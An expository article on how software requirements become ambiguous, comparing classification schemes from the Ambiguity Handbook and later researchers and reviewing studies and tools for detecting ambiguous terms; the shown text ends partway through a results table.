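# Types of ambiguity in software requirements: lexical, syntactic, semantic, pragmatic and vagueness

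## What makes a requirement ambiguous

A software requirement states what a system must do or what quality it must have. For example, a cash machine must return the card before it pays out the money, or a page must load within two seconds. The requirements specification is the document that collects a system's requirements. Programmers build from it, testers check the finished program against it, and it often forms part of the contract between buyer and builder, so a sentence that two people understand differently can lead to a faulty program and a lawsuit. Requirements engineering, the study of how people gather and write requirements, sorts the causes of these misunderstandings into five types: words with several meanings (lexical ambiguity), sentences with several grammatical structures (syntactic ambiguity), sentences with several logical forms (semantic ambiguity), dependence on context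 (pragmatic ambiguity), and terms without a sharp boundary (vagueness).

Most requirements documents are written in ordinary prose. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), known in the field as the Ambiguity Handbook, cites a University of Trento survey of businesses that needed software. Of the documents available for analysis, 71.8% were in plain natural language, 15.9% in structured natural language and 5.3% in a formalized language.

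Customers usually do not understand software development well enough to write a usable specification, and suppliers usually do not understand the customer's field. IEEE standard 830 (1998), a widely cited guide to software requirements specifications, therefore recommends that they write the specification together. The person who orders a system is often not the person who receives it. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) calls the first the "client" and the second the "customer". Readers also have different needs. Davis, Overmyer and colleagues, in *Identifying and Measuring Quality in a Software Requirements Specification*, expect customers, users and project managers to want easy prose, and think formal notation would be better for developers and testers, who want to know precisely what the system should do. By the time a developer has a question, the engineer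 who wrote the requirement has often moved to another project.

Under some definitions, a requirement cannot be ambiguous. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the current edition of the joint standard that replaced IEEE (1998) in 2011, defines a requirement as a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions", but a note adds that it does so unambiguously. In BLOG@CACM's *Effective Technical Definitions*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer objects to including such conditions in definitions. He criticizes an older IEEE definition that has "unambiguous" in its main clause, under which a sentence with two meanings would not be a requirement at all. Meyer points out that nearly every requirements document contains some ambiguity, and that a car that breaks the speed limit still has a speed. His objection is right, and it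 also applies to the note.

### Whose interpretation counts

The IEEE's definition of ambiguity is the strictest in use. A specification is unambiguous if and only if each requirement in it "has only one interpretation". To meet this standard, writers should at least use a single term for each characteristic of the product and include any term with several possible meanings in a glossary. Berry and colleagues answer that no specification meets this definition, because someone will always understand the text differently from someone else. They compare an unambiguous specification to a bug-free program, which doesn't exist either, though people do useful work with programs whose bugs they have learned to avoid. A project can still have a useful specification, one that most implementors, most customers and most users understand well enough for the software to do what most people expect in most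 circumstances.

That reply works only because the IEEE definition doesn't limit whose interpretation counts, so a single careless reader can make any sentence ambiguous. The rival definitions differ mainly in whose interpretations they count.

Alan Davis, the first author of the 1993 paper on measuring quality, proposed testing for ambiguity by giving a sentence from the specification to ten people and asking each of them what it means. If they give more than one interpretation, the sentence is probably ambiguous. Berry and colleagues would call it ambiguous without qualification. One of Davis's examples is a rule that a small display format applies "for up to 12 aircraft" and a large one otherwise, which leaves unclear which format applies to exactly 12.

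The test can reveal an ambiguity that no reader has noticed. A reader normally takes the first meaning that comes to mind and never sees the others, which Berry and colleagues call unconscious disambiguation. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) observe in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* that an inspector therefore learns little by asking colleagues whether a sentence is ambiguous. The inspector can avoid this problem by asking each colleague separately what the sentence means. Davis and colleagues use the same idea to grade a whole document. They divide the number of requirements that all reviewers interpret identically by the total number of requirements, so a document without ambiguity scores 1 and one in which reviewers disagree about every requirement scores 0.

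Ten readers can agree on a sentence that an eleventh would read differently. Suppose one person in twenty would take a sentence the second way, and readers choose independently. All ten then give the same answer with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the test misses the ambiguity about six times in ten. A 95% chance of catching it would require 59 readers. Kamsties and colleagues consider comparing several people's interpretations the most effective way to find ambiguities, but practical only for small sets of requirements.

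The test can also label a clear text ambiguous, because it counts a reader's mistake the same as a valid alternative reading. *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement*, by Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues, deals with this by defining a text as ambiguous if people can *reasonably* interpret it in more than one way.

Schneider, Martin and Tsai, quoted by Berry and colleagues, define ambiguity in terms of the system rather than its readers. An ambiguity exists when something essential to understanding the system's behaviour is "left undefined or defined in a way that can cause confusion and misunderstanding". This definition catches a case that ten readers would miss, in which everyone makes the same wrong guess about an undefined term. But it also covers essential terms that nobody would misread, such as "kilogram" left undefined in the specification for a shop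 scale. It expressly excludes language problems such as an uncertain pronoun, though these can lead two programmers to different interpretations as surely as an undefined term can. It also counts missing information as ambiguity, which some authors accept and others do not.

Kamsties and colleagues call a requirement ambiguous if it has "multiple interpretations despite the reader's knowledge of the RE context", where RE stands for requirements engineering. This context consists of the rest of the requirements document, the application domain (the organization and surroundings that the system serves), the system domain (how such software systems behave) and the development domain (how people build them). They leave out ordinary knowledge of the language and the world because they assume that writers and readers share it. They count both deliberate and accidental ambiguity, since an inspector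 can seldom tell them apart.

The requirement "Generate a dial tone" shows a strength of the definition. An outsider may find the requirement unclear because they don't know that standards fix the tone's frequency. An engineer who works on one country's telephone system knows the standard and sees one meaning, while an engineer who works on international systems knows several conflicting national standards and sees several meanings. Under the definition, the outsider's doubt does not count, and the requirement is clear in the national project but ambiguous in the international one.

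In that example, extra knowledge first removes meanings and then adds them. A harder case, from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, concerns a tank whose pumps must shut off if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Because the level varies continuously, the condition could refer to its mean over the past four seconds, its median, its root mean square (the square root of the average of the squared levels) or its minimum. The engineers who built the system did not notice the other readings and used the minimum. Berry and colleagues admit that they did the same at first, because the preceding text did not mention waves. They think the root mean square was the right choice, but that a reader had to know about the waves to see this.

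So the judge has to be somebody who knows the context. A reading of a text is an interpretation that a competent reader could reasonably adopt, and a text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings, whether or not anyone on the project has noticed the second. The weak point in these definitions is the word "competent". The pump engineers were surely competent by any ordinary standard, yet a project that tested its sentence on ten of them might well have got the same answer ten times.

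### When two readings matter

Two programmers can write quite different programs from one clear sentence. IEEE wants them to have that freedom, since a specification should limit the range of valid designs without choosing one. So in practice, two readings of a requirement matter for code only if they call for different outputs on some input the program can actually receive.

Suppose a function receives the judges' scores for a competitive dive as a list of whole numbers, and the requirement is, "Drop the highest and the lowest score and return the mean of the rest." If two judges gave the top score, a programmer could remove one of those scores or both.

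| Scores | Result if one copy goes | Result if every copy goes |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8, 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 4, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 6, 9, 9 | 7.5 | 6 |

The two readings agree when there are no ties. With ties they may still agree by coincidence, as in the second row, where the extra 4 and the extra 8 balance each other. In the third row they give different results, and one such input is enough to make the ambiguity real. If every judge gives a 9, removing every copy leaves nothing to average, which is a reason to prefer removing one copy but hardly proves that the writer meant it. If the competition's rules ruled out ties, the two readings would agree on every possible input and nobody would need to choose between them.

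When two scores tie for the top, it doesn't matter whether this function drops the earlier or the later one, because the mean is the same. But if the function had to return the remaining scores in their original order, the choice would change the result. With the list 9, 6, 9, 4, dropping the 4 and the first 9 leaves 6, 9, while dropping the 4 and the second 9 leaves 9, 6. Whether the difference between two readings matters therefore depends on what the program has to return as well as on the sentence.

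The water tank behaves in the same way. If waves swing the level evenly between 99 and 109 metres once a second, the mean is 104 and the minimum over any four seconds is 99, so a program that follows the minimum never stops the pumps. Berry and colleagues remark that all four interpretations would be identical in calm water, which is nearly true. When a flat surface rises at a steady rate, the mean over the past four seconds passes 100 metres two seconds after the water does, and the minimum four seconds after. Whether a two-second delay counts as a different output depends on how exact the shut-off has to be.

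*ClarifyGPT* (2023) applies the criterion to code written by language models. The model writes several programs for one requirement, and the method runs them all on the same generated inputs. If the outputs differ, it treats the requirement as ambiguous and groups the programs by their outputs. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) gives this approach some support, finding that ambiguous requirements increased variation both between models and between repeated attempts by one model. However, differing outputs can also come from an ordinary programming mistake. Identical outputs are weak evidence that a requirement is clear if the generated inputs include no case where its interpretations give different results, or if the model interprets an ambiguous requirement the same way every time.

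The criterion also covers only what a program returns. A user may reject a program that is slow or hard to maintain even though its answers are right, and *Skeleton Coding* (2026), a paper on controlling AI programming agents, proves that tests of returned values cannot do much to filter out such programs. Suppose that 40% of the programs a model would write behave correctly, and that only 10% are both correct and maintainable enough for the user. Tests can eliminate the other 60%, but every program in the 40% passes the same tests, so the chance that a surviving program is acceptable never rises above 10/40, or 25%, however many tests the user adds. Two readings of "the code must be easy to maintain" can therefore differ in ways that matter a great deal to the user even when no input separates them.

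### Coding tasks with hidden tests

A coding task for a language model starts with a written statement, which may be a single sentence about one function or a bug report that comes with a whole program. The model returns code, and automatic checks run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These checks are called hidden tests if the model cannot see them while it works. Usually the task counts as solved only if the code passes every test. A benchmark is a collection of tasks for comparing models, and a model's score is the share of tasks it solves. Developers also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

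Here the statement serves as the specification, and the tests determine which reading of it counts as correct. IEEE warns that an ambiguous requirement is generally not verifiable, meaning that no affordable check can establish whether the software meets it, but a hidden test still passes or fails the software. Kiyavitskaya and colleagues warn that testers, like everyone else, resolve ambiguity without noticing, and may then apply the wrong tests, accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

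If the hidden tests for the diving function include the scores 4, 6, 9, 9 with an expected result of 7.5, a program that drops both nines fails, although that is a defensible reading of the sentence. If no test has a tie for the top or bottom score, programs that drop one copy and programs that drop every copy both pass, and the test results don't reveal the ambiguity. In training, the test that expects 7.5 also pushes the model towards dropping a single copy, even when later users mean something else by the same words.

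## The Ambiguity Handbook and the classifications around it

The names of these types come from linguistics, and the Ambiguity Handbook of 2003 did much to bring them into requirements engineering. Daniel Berry and Erik Kamsties, software engineering researchers at Waterloo and Essen, wrote it with Michael Krieger, who had a doctorate in mathematics and a law degree and worked in UCLA's computer science department and at a Los Angeles law firm. Berry and Kamsties had come across ambiguous sentences while helping customers work out their requirements, and Krieger had come across them while drafting contracts. They replaced these sentences with published ones to protect their clients, so the handbook shows what kinds of ambiguity occur in such work but not how often.

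Berry and colleagues took their categories of ambiguity from linguistics, computational linguistics and philosophy. They took little from legal classifications, even though contracts, like requirements specifications, are written in ordinary language by a professional who has a client from another field and has to foresee everything that might happen. Legal classifications have more to do with settling a dispute over a clause than with what makes the clause doubtful. Berry and colleagues also took a distinction from software engineering, between ambiguities that any reader with an ear for language can spot and those that only someone who knows the subject can spot, as in the example of the water tank with waves in it.

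The Handbook deals mainly with the language side. Kamsties had already worked on both sides with Barbara Paech, and Kamsties and Paech (2000), in *Taming Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, published an early version of the whole scheme. Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, a set of lecture slides, drew it as a single tree. The linguistic branch has seven types:

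- Lexical ambiguity: a word has several meanings, either unrelated ("bank") or related ("green").
- Syntactic ambiguity: a sentence has several grammatical structures with different meanings.
- Semantic ambiguity: the words and grammar are settled but the logical form is not, as when "all" and "a" interact.
- Pragmatic ambiguity: the context allows several meanings, for example of "it" or "now".
- Vagueness: a term such as "fast" has borderline cases that no inquiry can settle.
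- Generality: a term such as "cousin" has one broad meaning that covers many specific cases.
- Language error: a mistake in using the language leads the reader to a meaning the writer did not intend.

The other branch is requirements-specific ambiguity, which a reader notices only with knowledge of the project. It has four types, one for each kind of knowledge:

- Requirements-document ambiguity: "the roads" could mean any of several sets of roads mentioned earlier in the document.
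- Application-domain ambiguity: a bank's "minimum balance" could apply to the monthly average or to every single day.
- System-domain ambiguity: the bits in a message could count from the left or from the right.
- Development-domain ambiguity: a statement that lift doors stay shut between floors could be a job for the programmer or a fact about the hardware.

### What the Handbook leaves out

Berry and colleagues define generality but give no advice on it, because whether a general word seems unclear depends on what the writer and reader expect. For example, someone who hears that Sue is visiting her cousin doesn't need to know the cousin's sex. This is a good reason to leave generality out of a book about language, but a weaker one for a book about programs, because a program has to do something specific even where its requirements are general.

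The Ambiguity Handbook also leaves out conversational implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it, on the grounds that it doesn't concern contracts and requirements documents. That is hard to accept, because requirements can also suggest things they don't state. For example, "Customers who pay by card may cancel within 14 days" suggests that customers who pay cash may not cancel. One programmer might remove the cancel button for cash customers, while another might leave it in place. The Handbook includes an escalator sign, "Shoes must be worn. Dogs must be carried", whose two sentences have the same form. People know from ordinary life, not from the grammar, that they need shoes but don't need to bring a dog.

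The Handbook also doesn't cover missing information, which Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg count as a source of ambiguity. Their example is a requirement for "a means for protecting a small group of human beings" from a hostile environment, which an igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station would all satisfy. The Handbook covers vague phrases such as "small group" but not the missing cost, size and materials, which explain most of the difference between an igloo and a space station.

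### Language error

Berry and colleagues added language error from their own experience, and Berry still marked it as new in slides four years later. Their example is "Every light has their switch." The subject and verb are singular, but the pronoun is "their", which they treat as plural. The writer may have meant that each light has its own switch and chosen the wrong pronoun, or may have meant all the lights together, which could share one switch. In a room with three lights, an electrician might therefore install three switches or one.

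A mistake alone does not create this kind of ambiguity. "Everybody brings their lunch" breaks the same rule and nobody misunderstands it. In other sentences, whether there is a mistake depends on what the writer meant. Berry's example is "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam." By the strict rule, "only" limits the word that follows it, so the filter marks suspected spam but does not delete it. Most native speakers put "only" before the verb whatever it limits, and would take the sentence to mean that the filter marks suspected spam and nothing else. Both are sensible requirements for a spam filter, so a misunderstanding can arise when the writer follows the strict rule and the reader does not, or the reverse.

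The category is weak because it relies on rules most speakers don't follow. Berry and colleagues concede that a majority of native English speakers are probably "incompetent" in these ways, and dictionaries now accept "their" after "every". If "their" is correct, the sentence about the lights contains no error, yet it still has two readings. "Language error" describes how an ambiguity arose, which a reader often can't tell from the document alone. Berry and colleagues were also unsure where to put the category. They introduced it in 2003 as a kind of pragmatic ambiguity, and in 2007 Berry listed it as a separate type.

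### How the types change from one scheme to the next

Gleich, Creighton and Kof (2010), in *Ambiguity Detection*, adapted the Handbook's types for a tool that would search documents for risky wording. They counted 39 types of ambiguity, vagueness and generality in the Handbook and turned 27 of them into search patterns. Of the other 12, four were isolated examples with no general rule behind them, seven required a grasp of meaning or context that software of the time lacked, and one concerned formal notation. Siemens's internal writing rules raised the total to 38 patterns. For each pattern, the researchers recorded the level of language at which the ambiguity arises and, separately, the level at which software can find it. For instance, the word "they" causes a pragmatic ambiguity, but a simple word search will find it.

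*Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2014) contains a guide for engineers whose software has to comply with a law. The guide lists six types of ambiguity: lexical, syntactic, semantic, vagueness, incompleteness and referential. It has no pragmatic type, although its semantic type depends on context. Its example of semantic ambiguity is "Fred and Ethel are married", since they may be married to each other or to other people.

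Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, kept the lexical, syntactic and semantic levels, mostly left out pragmatics, and treated vagueness and missing information as separate phenomena.

The table shows where each scheme puts the same problems.

| Problem | Berry and colleagues | Kamsties and Paech, then Kamsties and colleagues | Gleich and colleagues | Massey and colleagues | Gervasi and colleagues |
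|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun with two possible nouns | pragmatic, bordering on semantic; also structural | requirements-document, then linguistic | pragmatic | referential | syntactic; elsewhere semantic |
| "And" and "or" in one sentence | syntactic and semantic | semantic, then structural | syntactic and semantic | not discussed | syntactic |
| Scope of "all" and "a" | semantic | semantic | semantic and pragmatic | not discussed | syntactic |
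| "Up to 12" | vague | lexical | semantic | not discussed | not discussed |
| "Fast" | vague | vague | semantic and pragmatic | vague | vague, so not ambiguous |
| Missing information | outside the scheme | a cause of ambiguity, not a type | "tbd" and "etc." are semantic and pragmatic | incompleteness | absence, so not ambiguous |
| Reading that needs domain knowledge | outside the scheme | application, system or development domain | no pattern | no type | set aside with pragmatics |

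The classifications differ most on pronouns. In one of Kamsties and Paech's examples, a customer enters a card and a numeric code, and "If it is not valid then the ATM rejects the card." The rule covers a mistyped code if "it" refers to the code, but not if "it" refers to the card. Berry and colleagues list referential ambiguity under semantic ambiguity, discuss it under pragmatic ambiguity, and put pronouns under structural ambiguity in their advice to writers. Kamsties and Paech treated an unclear pronoun as an ambiguity that depends on the surrounding document. A year later, Kamsties and colleagues moved it to the linguistic branch and kept a separate "discourse" type for unclear links between requirements that don't involve pronouns or similar expressions.

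Gervasi and colleagues describe how readers work out what a pronoun refers to. A reader uses grammar to rule out nouns of the wrong number or gender, then meaning to rule out things that don't fit the verb, and then context to choose among the rest. Pronoun ambiguity is hard to classify because any of these steps can reasonably give it its name, making it syntactic, semantic or pragmatic.

Their argument about coordination, the joining of phrases by "and" or "or", is more ambitious. In their example, "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month", the deadline may cover both actions or only the notification. They call this ambiguity syntactic because brackets would settle it. They argue that pronouns and words such as "all" also cause syntactic ambiguity, because brackets to show scope and numbers to link each pronoun to its noun would remove it. But a suitable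 notation could remove almost any ambiguity. Numbering the senses of words, as dictionaries do, would make "bank" unambiguous without making lexical ambiguity syntactic. The bracket test works well for "and" and "or", where the grammar allows two structures. For pronouns and words such as "all", it mostly shows that a better notation would help.

Counting incompleteness as ambiguity changes the total number of ambiguities found in a document, whereas moving a pronoun from one type to another does not. Massey and colleagues count incomplete statements as ambiguous because they lack a single clear interpretation, and because earlier work on privacy policies and software treated incompleteness as something engineers must fix before a system can comply. By their rule, a pasta recipe that tells the cook to combine flour, eggs and salt without giving quantities is ambiguous. Gervasi and colleagues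 would say that the recipe omits the quantities but may be unambiguous in what it does state. The same document can therefore appear much more ambiguous under one scheme than under the other, even if inspectors notice the same things.

### Why the types overlap

Berry and colleagues state that their types are not mutually exclusive. Sometimes this only means that one sentence contains several ambiguities. "No one has seen a pig with wings" leaves open whether winged pigs exist, and whether the wings belong to the pig or people look through them. An inspector can simply record each ambiguity under its own type.

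A harder kind of overlap occurs when a single ambiguity fits several types. Kamsties and colleagues give the tank's water level as an example of application-domain ambiguity, but later in the same paper they write that it could be either a polysemy (a word with related meanings) or a system-domain ambiguity. Gleich and colleagues met this problem throughout their work, and 22 of the 28 entries in their published list have two or three levels of ambiguity.

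The types overlap because they are defined by different criteria. Lexical, syntactic and semantic ambiguity differ in their linguistic source. Vagueness means that the possible readings form a continuous range instead of a few separate options. Language error is defined by the writer's mistake, and the domain types by what a reader has to know. The ambiguity in the tank example comes from the word "level", and a reader needs to know about the waves to see it, so it belongs under both headings.

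The phrase "up to 12" in the aircraft rule, however, has only two readings, with nothing in between. Berry and colleagues classify it as vague, but their own definition of vagueness requires borderline cases, so Kamsties and Paech's label, "lexical", is better.

The Handbook's tree works better as a checklist than as a strict classification, because not every item belongs in exactly one place. Kamsties and Paech also presented theirs as a checklist.

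### Sorting by source or by consequence

Lawyers classify ambiguity differently. Once a court has found a clause ambiguous, it doesn't need to know whether a pronoun or an adjective caused the ambiguity. The traditional rule in British and American law is to interpret a doubtful clause against the party that wrote it. To avoid this, many contracts name all the parties as joint authors. Berry and colleagues expect a truly ambiguous clause in such a contract to drop out of the contract and be renegotiated.

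Building on Gervasi and Zowghi's *On the Role of Ambiguity in RE* (2010), Gervasi and colleagues propose something similar for software, based on who noticed the ambiguity. If both the writer and the reader noticed it, Gervasi and colleagues assume that the writer left the choice open on purpose, so any reading gives a correct program. If only the writer noticed, the program will be correct but perhaps needlessly elaborate. For example, a programmer might build a full calendar with leap years for "within a month" when the customer would have accepted 30 days. If only the reader noticed, the reader may wrongly assume that every reading is acceptable. If neither noticed, the program is correct only if they happen to understand the sentence the same way.

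This classification is closer to what a project team wants to know, but an inspector usually can't use it. The inspector would have to know what both people were thinking, and if neither has noticed an ambiguity, there is nothing yet to classify. The classification also assumes that a writer who knowingly leaves an ambiguity in accepts every reading, when the writer may have been short of time. An inspector can sort ambiguities by linguistic source using only the text, before anyone writes code.

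The best argument for the Handbook's approach is that it helps inspectors who have seen only one meaning of a requirement. Many checklists merely ask whether a requirement is ambiguous, which gives such inspectors little help. Kamsties and colleagues replaced that question with specific ones, such as whether a phrase can refer to more than one object in other requirements. The types of ambiguity also give some guidance on remedies. Kamsties and Paech point out that a glossary deals only with lexical ambiguity, so it does not resolve ambiguous pronouns or ambiguous uses of "and" and "or".

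Gleich and colleagues' tool offers some evidence that lists of this kind work. On about 100 German and English sentences from real requirements documents, it found four times as many genuine ambiguities as the average human analyst. However, it searches for particular words and constructions, so it would have found the same sentences whatever types its makers had assigned to them. The types don't affect the remedies either. Replacing "it" with "the card" fixes the cash machine's rule whether the problem is syntactic, semantic or pragmatic.

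Kiyavitskaya and colleagues did not use the types when they examined a small specification for a video rental shop. They listed plural subjects, passive verbs and weak phrases, explained why each causes trouble, and often gave a remedy. They also noticed that the specification uses both "tape" and "video" without making clear whether they are the same thing. This problem has no obvious place in the tree, since it can arise even when each word has only one meaning. Using one word throughout solves it.

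The source of an ambiguity is also a poor guide to how much harm it will do. In one requirements document, Kamsties found 4 linguistic ambiguities and 54 requirements-specific ones, so a check limited to language would have missed 93% of them. These counts come from a single document, and some of the 54 may be polysemies, which Kamsties and colleagues count as requirements-specific and the Handbook counts as lexical. Kamsties and colleagues add that readers can usually resolve linguistic ambiguities themselves, except for lexical and referential ones. Ribeiro's doctoral thesis at Waterloo (2016) cites studies suggesting that the inspections and discussions projects hold anyway tend to resolve ambiguity in general.

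Massey and colleagues asked volunteers whether engineers should be able to turn individual paragraphs of a health records regulation into compliant software. The volunteers had marked unintentional ambiguities in 89% of the paragraphs they thought engineers could not implement, and in 48% of those they thought engineers could. These are opinions, since nobody built the software, but they suggest that many ambiguities don't prevent engineers from implementing a paragraph.

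The same ambiguity can be harmless or harmful depending on how the programmer implements the requirement, even though its type doesn't change. If the system deletes the user and sends the notification on the same day, it satisfies both readings of "within a month". If it sends the notification after ten days and deletes the user after sixty, it satisfies only the reading in which the deadline applies to the notification alone.

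The labels do matter in statistics. Two studies that find the same ambiguities in a document will report different numbers of syntactic ones if one follows Gervasi and colleagues and the other follows the Handbook's definitions. The first will count doubtful pronouns and every sentence in which the scope of "all" is unclear, and the second will leave most of these out.

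## Lexical ambiguity: words and domain terms with several meanings

Common words usually have several meanings. Kamsties and colleagues cite a figure, attributed to the Oxford English Dictionary, that the 500 most used English words have an average of 23 meanings each. Berry and colleagues divide lexical ambiguity into two kinds. In homonymy, two words with separate histories look and sound alike, such as the "bank" that lends money and the "bank" of a river. In polysemy, one word has several related meanings. For example, "green" can describe a colour, a vigorous young person or an unripe fruit.

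Word history is an awkward test for homonymy, because even the two kinds of "bank", the standard example, are connected with the same Old English word for a bench in the dictionary entries that Berry and colleagues quote. Programmers only need to know whether the meanings are close enough today for a reader to mistake one for the other.

Kamsties and colleagues consider polysemy a much larger problem in requirements than homonymy, because a reader needs more detailed context to choose between related meanings. If a customer deposits money at the bank, the context rules out a riverbank. But in one of their requirements for the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet, "the Tamagotchi is set to its defaults" when the user inserts a paper strip. The name can mean the plastic toy or the creature on its screen, and each can have defaults. If the toy also keeps the time, resetting the toy would reset the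 clock, but resetting only the creature would not.

Less closely related meanings can cause the same trouble when a project combines two fields. "The system shall record each movement of the mouse" is clear in the specification for a drawing program, but in the specification for an animal laboratory's software, "mouse" could mean the pointing device or the animal.

### Systematic polysemy

Knowing the meanings of "green" doesn't help a reader with any other word. Some pairs of meanings, however, recur across a whole class of words, which is called systematic polysemy. Berry and colleagues describe three such pairs:

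- An individual object or a type of object. "I like this jacket" can refer to one jacket or to the model. In the same way, "A member may borrow a book only once" can refer to a copy or a title. If a library has two copies of *Emma*, a member who has returned one can borrow the other under the first reading but not under the second.
- A process or its product. "Building", "shot" and "writing" can each name an activity or what comes of it. Suppose a page has to show the number of translations, and a translator throws away a finished leaflet and translates it again. The page should show 2 if it counts acts of translating and 1 if it counts translated texts.
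- Current behaviour or general capability. "This is a fast car" can describe how the car is moving now or what it can do.

Kamsties and colleagues add the volatile-persistent pair, which closely resembles the example of the car. In their requirement, when the user presses two buttons at once, "the alarm is turned off". The buttons might stop the present noise or disable the alarm altogether, and in a smoke detector the wrong choice could kill somebody. Both programs go quiet at first, so a tester can tell them apart only when the alarm should next sound.

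These pairs help inspectors with words that no checklist contains. For any noun ending in "-tion", for example, an inspector can ask whether the writer means the activity or the result.

### When groups use a term differently

People from different fields bring different vocabularies to a project. Dalpiaz, van der Schalk and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Terminological Ambiguity in User Stories*, use a scheme with four possible relations between the terms of two people:

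| | Same thing | Different things |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Consensus: both say "bank" for the financial institution | Conflict: one means the institution, the other the riverside |
| Different words | Correspondence: one says "car", the other "automobile" | Contrast: one describes road vehicles, the other banks |

Contrast creates no ambiguity, though it may show that a requirement is missing. In a conflict, two people use the same word with different meanings, and this lexical ambiguity is hard to notice because each of them may know only one meaning. For example, a lawyer who says that a contract has been executed may mean that the parties have signed it or that they have carried it out, while a programmer executes a program by running it. A system that archives contracts "on execution" could therefore archive them years too early. Töws and Van Holland, in *Determining Domain-Specific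 Differences of Polysemic Words Using Context Information*, use the example of "platform", which can mean a computing platform, a railway platform, the common base of several car models or a piece of scaffolding. Davis's ten readers would probably miss the ambiguity if all of them were railway engineers.

Groups within one project can also use the same word differently. In the user stories for one website, Dalpiaz and colleagues found that "content" meant a media element, such as a picture, when administrators edited it, but could also include text when users added it to a profile. If one team builds the editor and another builds the upload form, users may upload text that administrators cannot open.

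People in different fields can understand a word differently even when its dictionary meaning is the same. In *An NLP Approach for Cross-domain Ambiguity Detection in Requirements Engineering*, Ferrari and Esuli classify "windows" (an operating system or panes of glass) as lexical ambiguity. They classify "machine" as pragmatic, because a doctor may think of a particular diagnostic device, and "interface" as general, because it covers both hardware and software. All three words can mislead people in a meeting, and agreeing on a definition of each would solve the problem.

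### Two words for one thing

Correspondence, the problem that "tape" and "video" caused in the video rental shop's specification, also occurs in the website's user stories. One story lets visitors view the "media gallery", and another lets administrators edit a "gallery". If these are the same gallery, visitors should see an administrator's changes. A programmer who thinks they are two galleries will store them separately, and visitors will never see the changes. Dalpiaz and colleagues count this as lexical ambiguity. They point out that most synonyms are only near-synonyms, so a reader can reasonably suspect that a writer who changes the word means something else.

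They tested how well people find near-synonyms in user stories. A user story is a requirement in a fixed form, such as "As a student, I want to receive my grades via e-mail", usually followed by a reason. The participants were 57 master's students at Utrecht University in 2018, who formed 28 groups. Each group found a real set of at least 50 stories, for a total of 2,067. Two other groups then marked the near-synonyms in each set without a time limit, which took them two to three hours, and settled their differences with the group that had found the set. A third group then had 30 minutes with the stories on paper, and a fourth had 30 minutes with a software tool. The group that had found the set compiled a final list of genuine cases from all four results.

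The tool scores each pair of terms with a weighted average of the similarity between the two words (two-thirds) and the similarity between the stories in which only one of them appears (one-third). In the paper's worked example, "student" and "professor" have a word similarity of 0.34 and a context similarity of 0.66, which gives a score of about 0.45. The tool colours any pair scoring 0.35 or more as highly ambiguous. Because words for different things can appear in very similar contexts, this can include pairs that nobody would confuse, such as "student" and "professor".

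On average, the groups working on paper found 37% of the pairs on the final list, against 25% for the groups with the tool, a statistically significant difference. Of the pairs they marked, 60% were on the list, against 51% with the tool, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison was somewhat biased against the tool, because every group had already practised marking by hand twice and at least eight groups hardly knew how to use the software. Several groups also said they did not know the field well enough to tell whether a pair was a genuine problem.

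Agreement was very poor. Of more than 1,032 marked ambiguities, only two were found by all four groups working on the same set. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.205. These figures make agreement look worse than it was, partly because half the groups had only 30 minutes and a set with 100 terms contains 4,950 pairs to consider. If kappa was calculated only from pairs that somebody had marked, it also left out the thousands that all four groups had passed over. Even so, the final list is a doubtful standard for measuring success, and in most of their reports the students called it incomplete. The experiment also can't show which near-synonyms would have caused harm, because nobody built software from the stories.

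### Measuring shifts in meaning with word embeddings

Researchers have tried to find conflicting terms before a project's first meeting by comparing how each field uses its words. They use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that a program learns by predicting which words appear near each other. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

Ferrari and Gnesi (2017), in *Detecting domain-specific ambiguities*, began with common computer science words such as "system" and "database" and estimated how far their meaning changes in other fields. Ferrari, Esuli and Gnesi, in *Identification of Cross-domain Ambiguity with Language Models*, then developed a method that can also detect words from outside computer science. Ferrari and Esuli refined and tested it. It works as follows:

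1. Download up to 10,000 Wikipedia pages for each field.
2. Train a separate set of embeddings on each field's pages, with 50 numbers for each word.
3. Select the nouns that are frequent in one field and at least 30% as frequent in another.
4. For each of these nouns, list the 100 most similar words in each field, with their similarity values.
5. Give the noun a high score if the lists differ.

The score of a noun *t* is

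score(*t*) = Σ Var(*s*₁(*w*), …, *s*ₙ(*w*)) / *r*(*w*),

where the sum covers every word *w* on any of the lists, *s*ᵢ(*w*) is its similarity to *t* in field *i* (zero if it is not on that list), and *r*(*w*) is its best position on any list. Take two fields and a word that heads one list with a similarity of 0.8 but is missing from the other. The variance of 0.8 and 0 is 0.16, so the word adds 0.16 to the score. In tenth place, it would add only 0.016.

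Some of the results are convincing. The neighbours of "formula" are logical terms in computer science, words such as "elemental" and "mixing" in medicine, and "mclaren" and "ferrari" in sport. The neighbours of "argument" include "proposition" and "predicate" in computer science, and "opinion" and "criticism" in medicine.

To compare the rankings with human judgement, Ferrari and Esuli imagined seven projects that each combined two to five fields. For each project, they took the ten highest-ranked nouns and ten others at random, and drew three sets of sentences for each noun, with one sentence per field. Two people rated, on a four-point scale, whether the noun had the same meaning in all the sentences of a set. The table gives the share of pairs of a top-ten noun and a random noun where the raters found the top-ten noun more ambiguous. This share excludes pairs with equal ratings, and guessing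 would give 0.5.

| Project | Fields | Ferrari and Esuli's own ratings | Crowd workers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light controller | 2 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Mechanical design software | 2 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Medical software | 2 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
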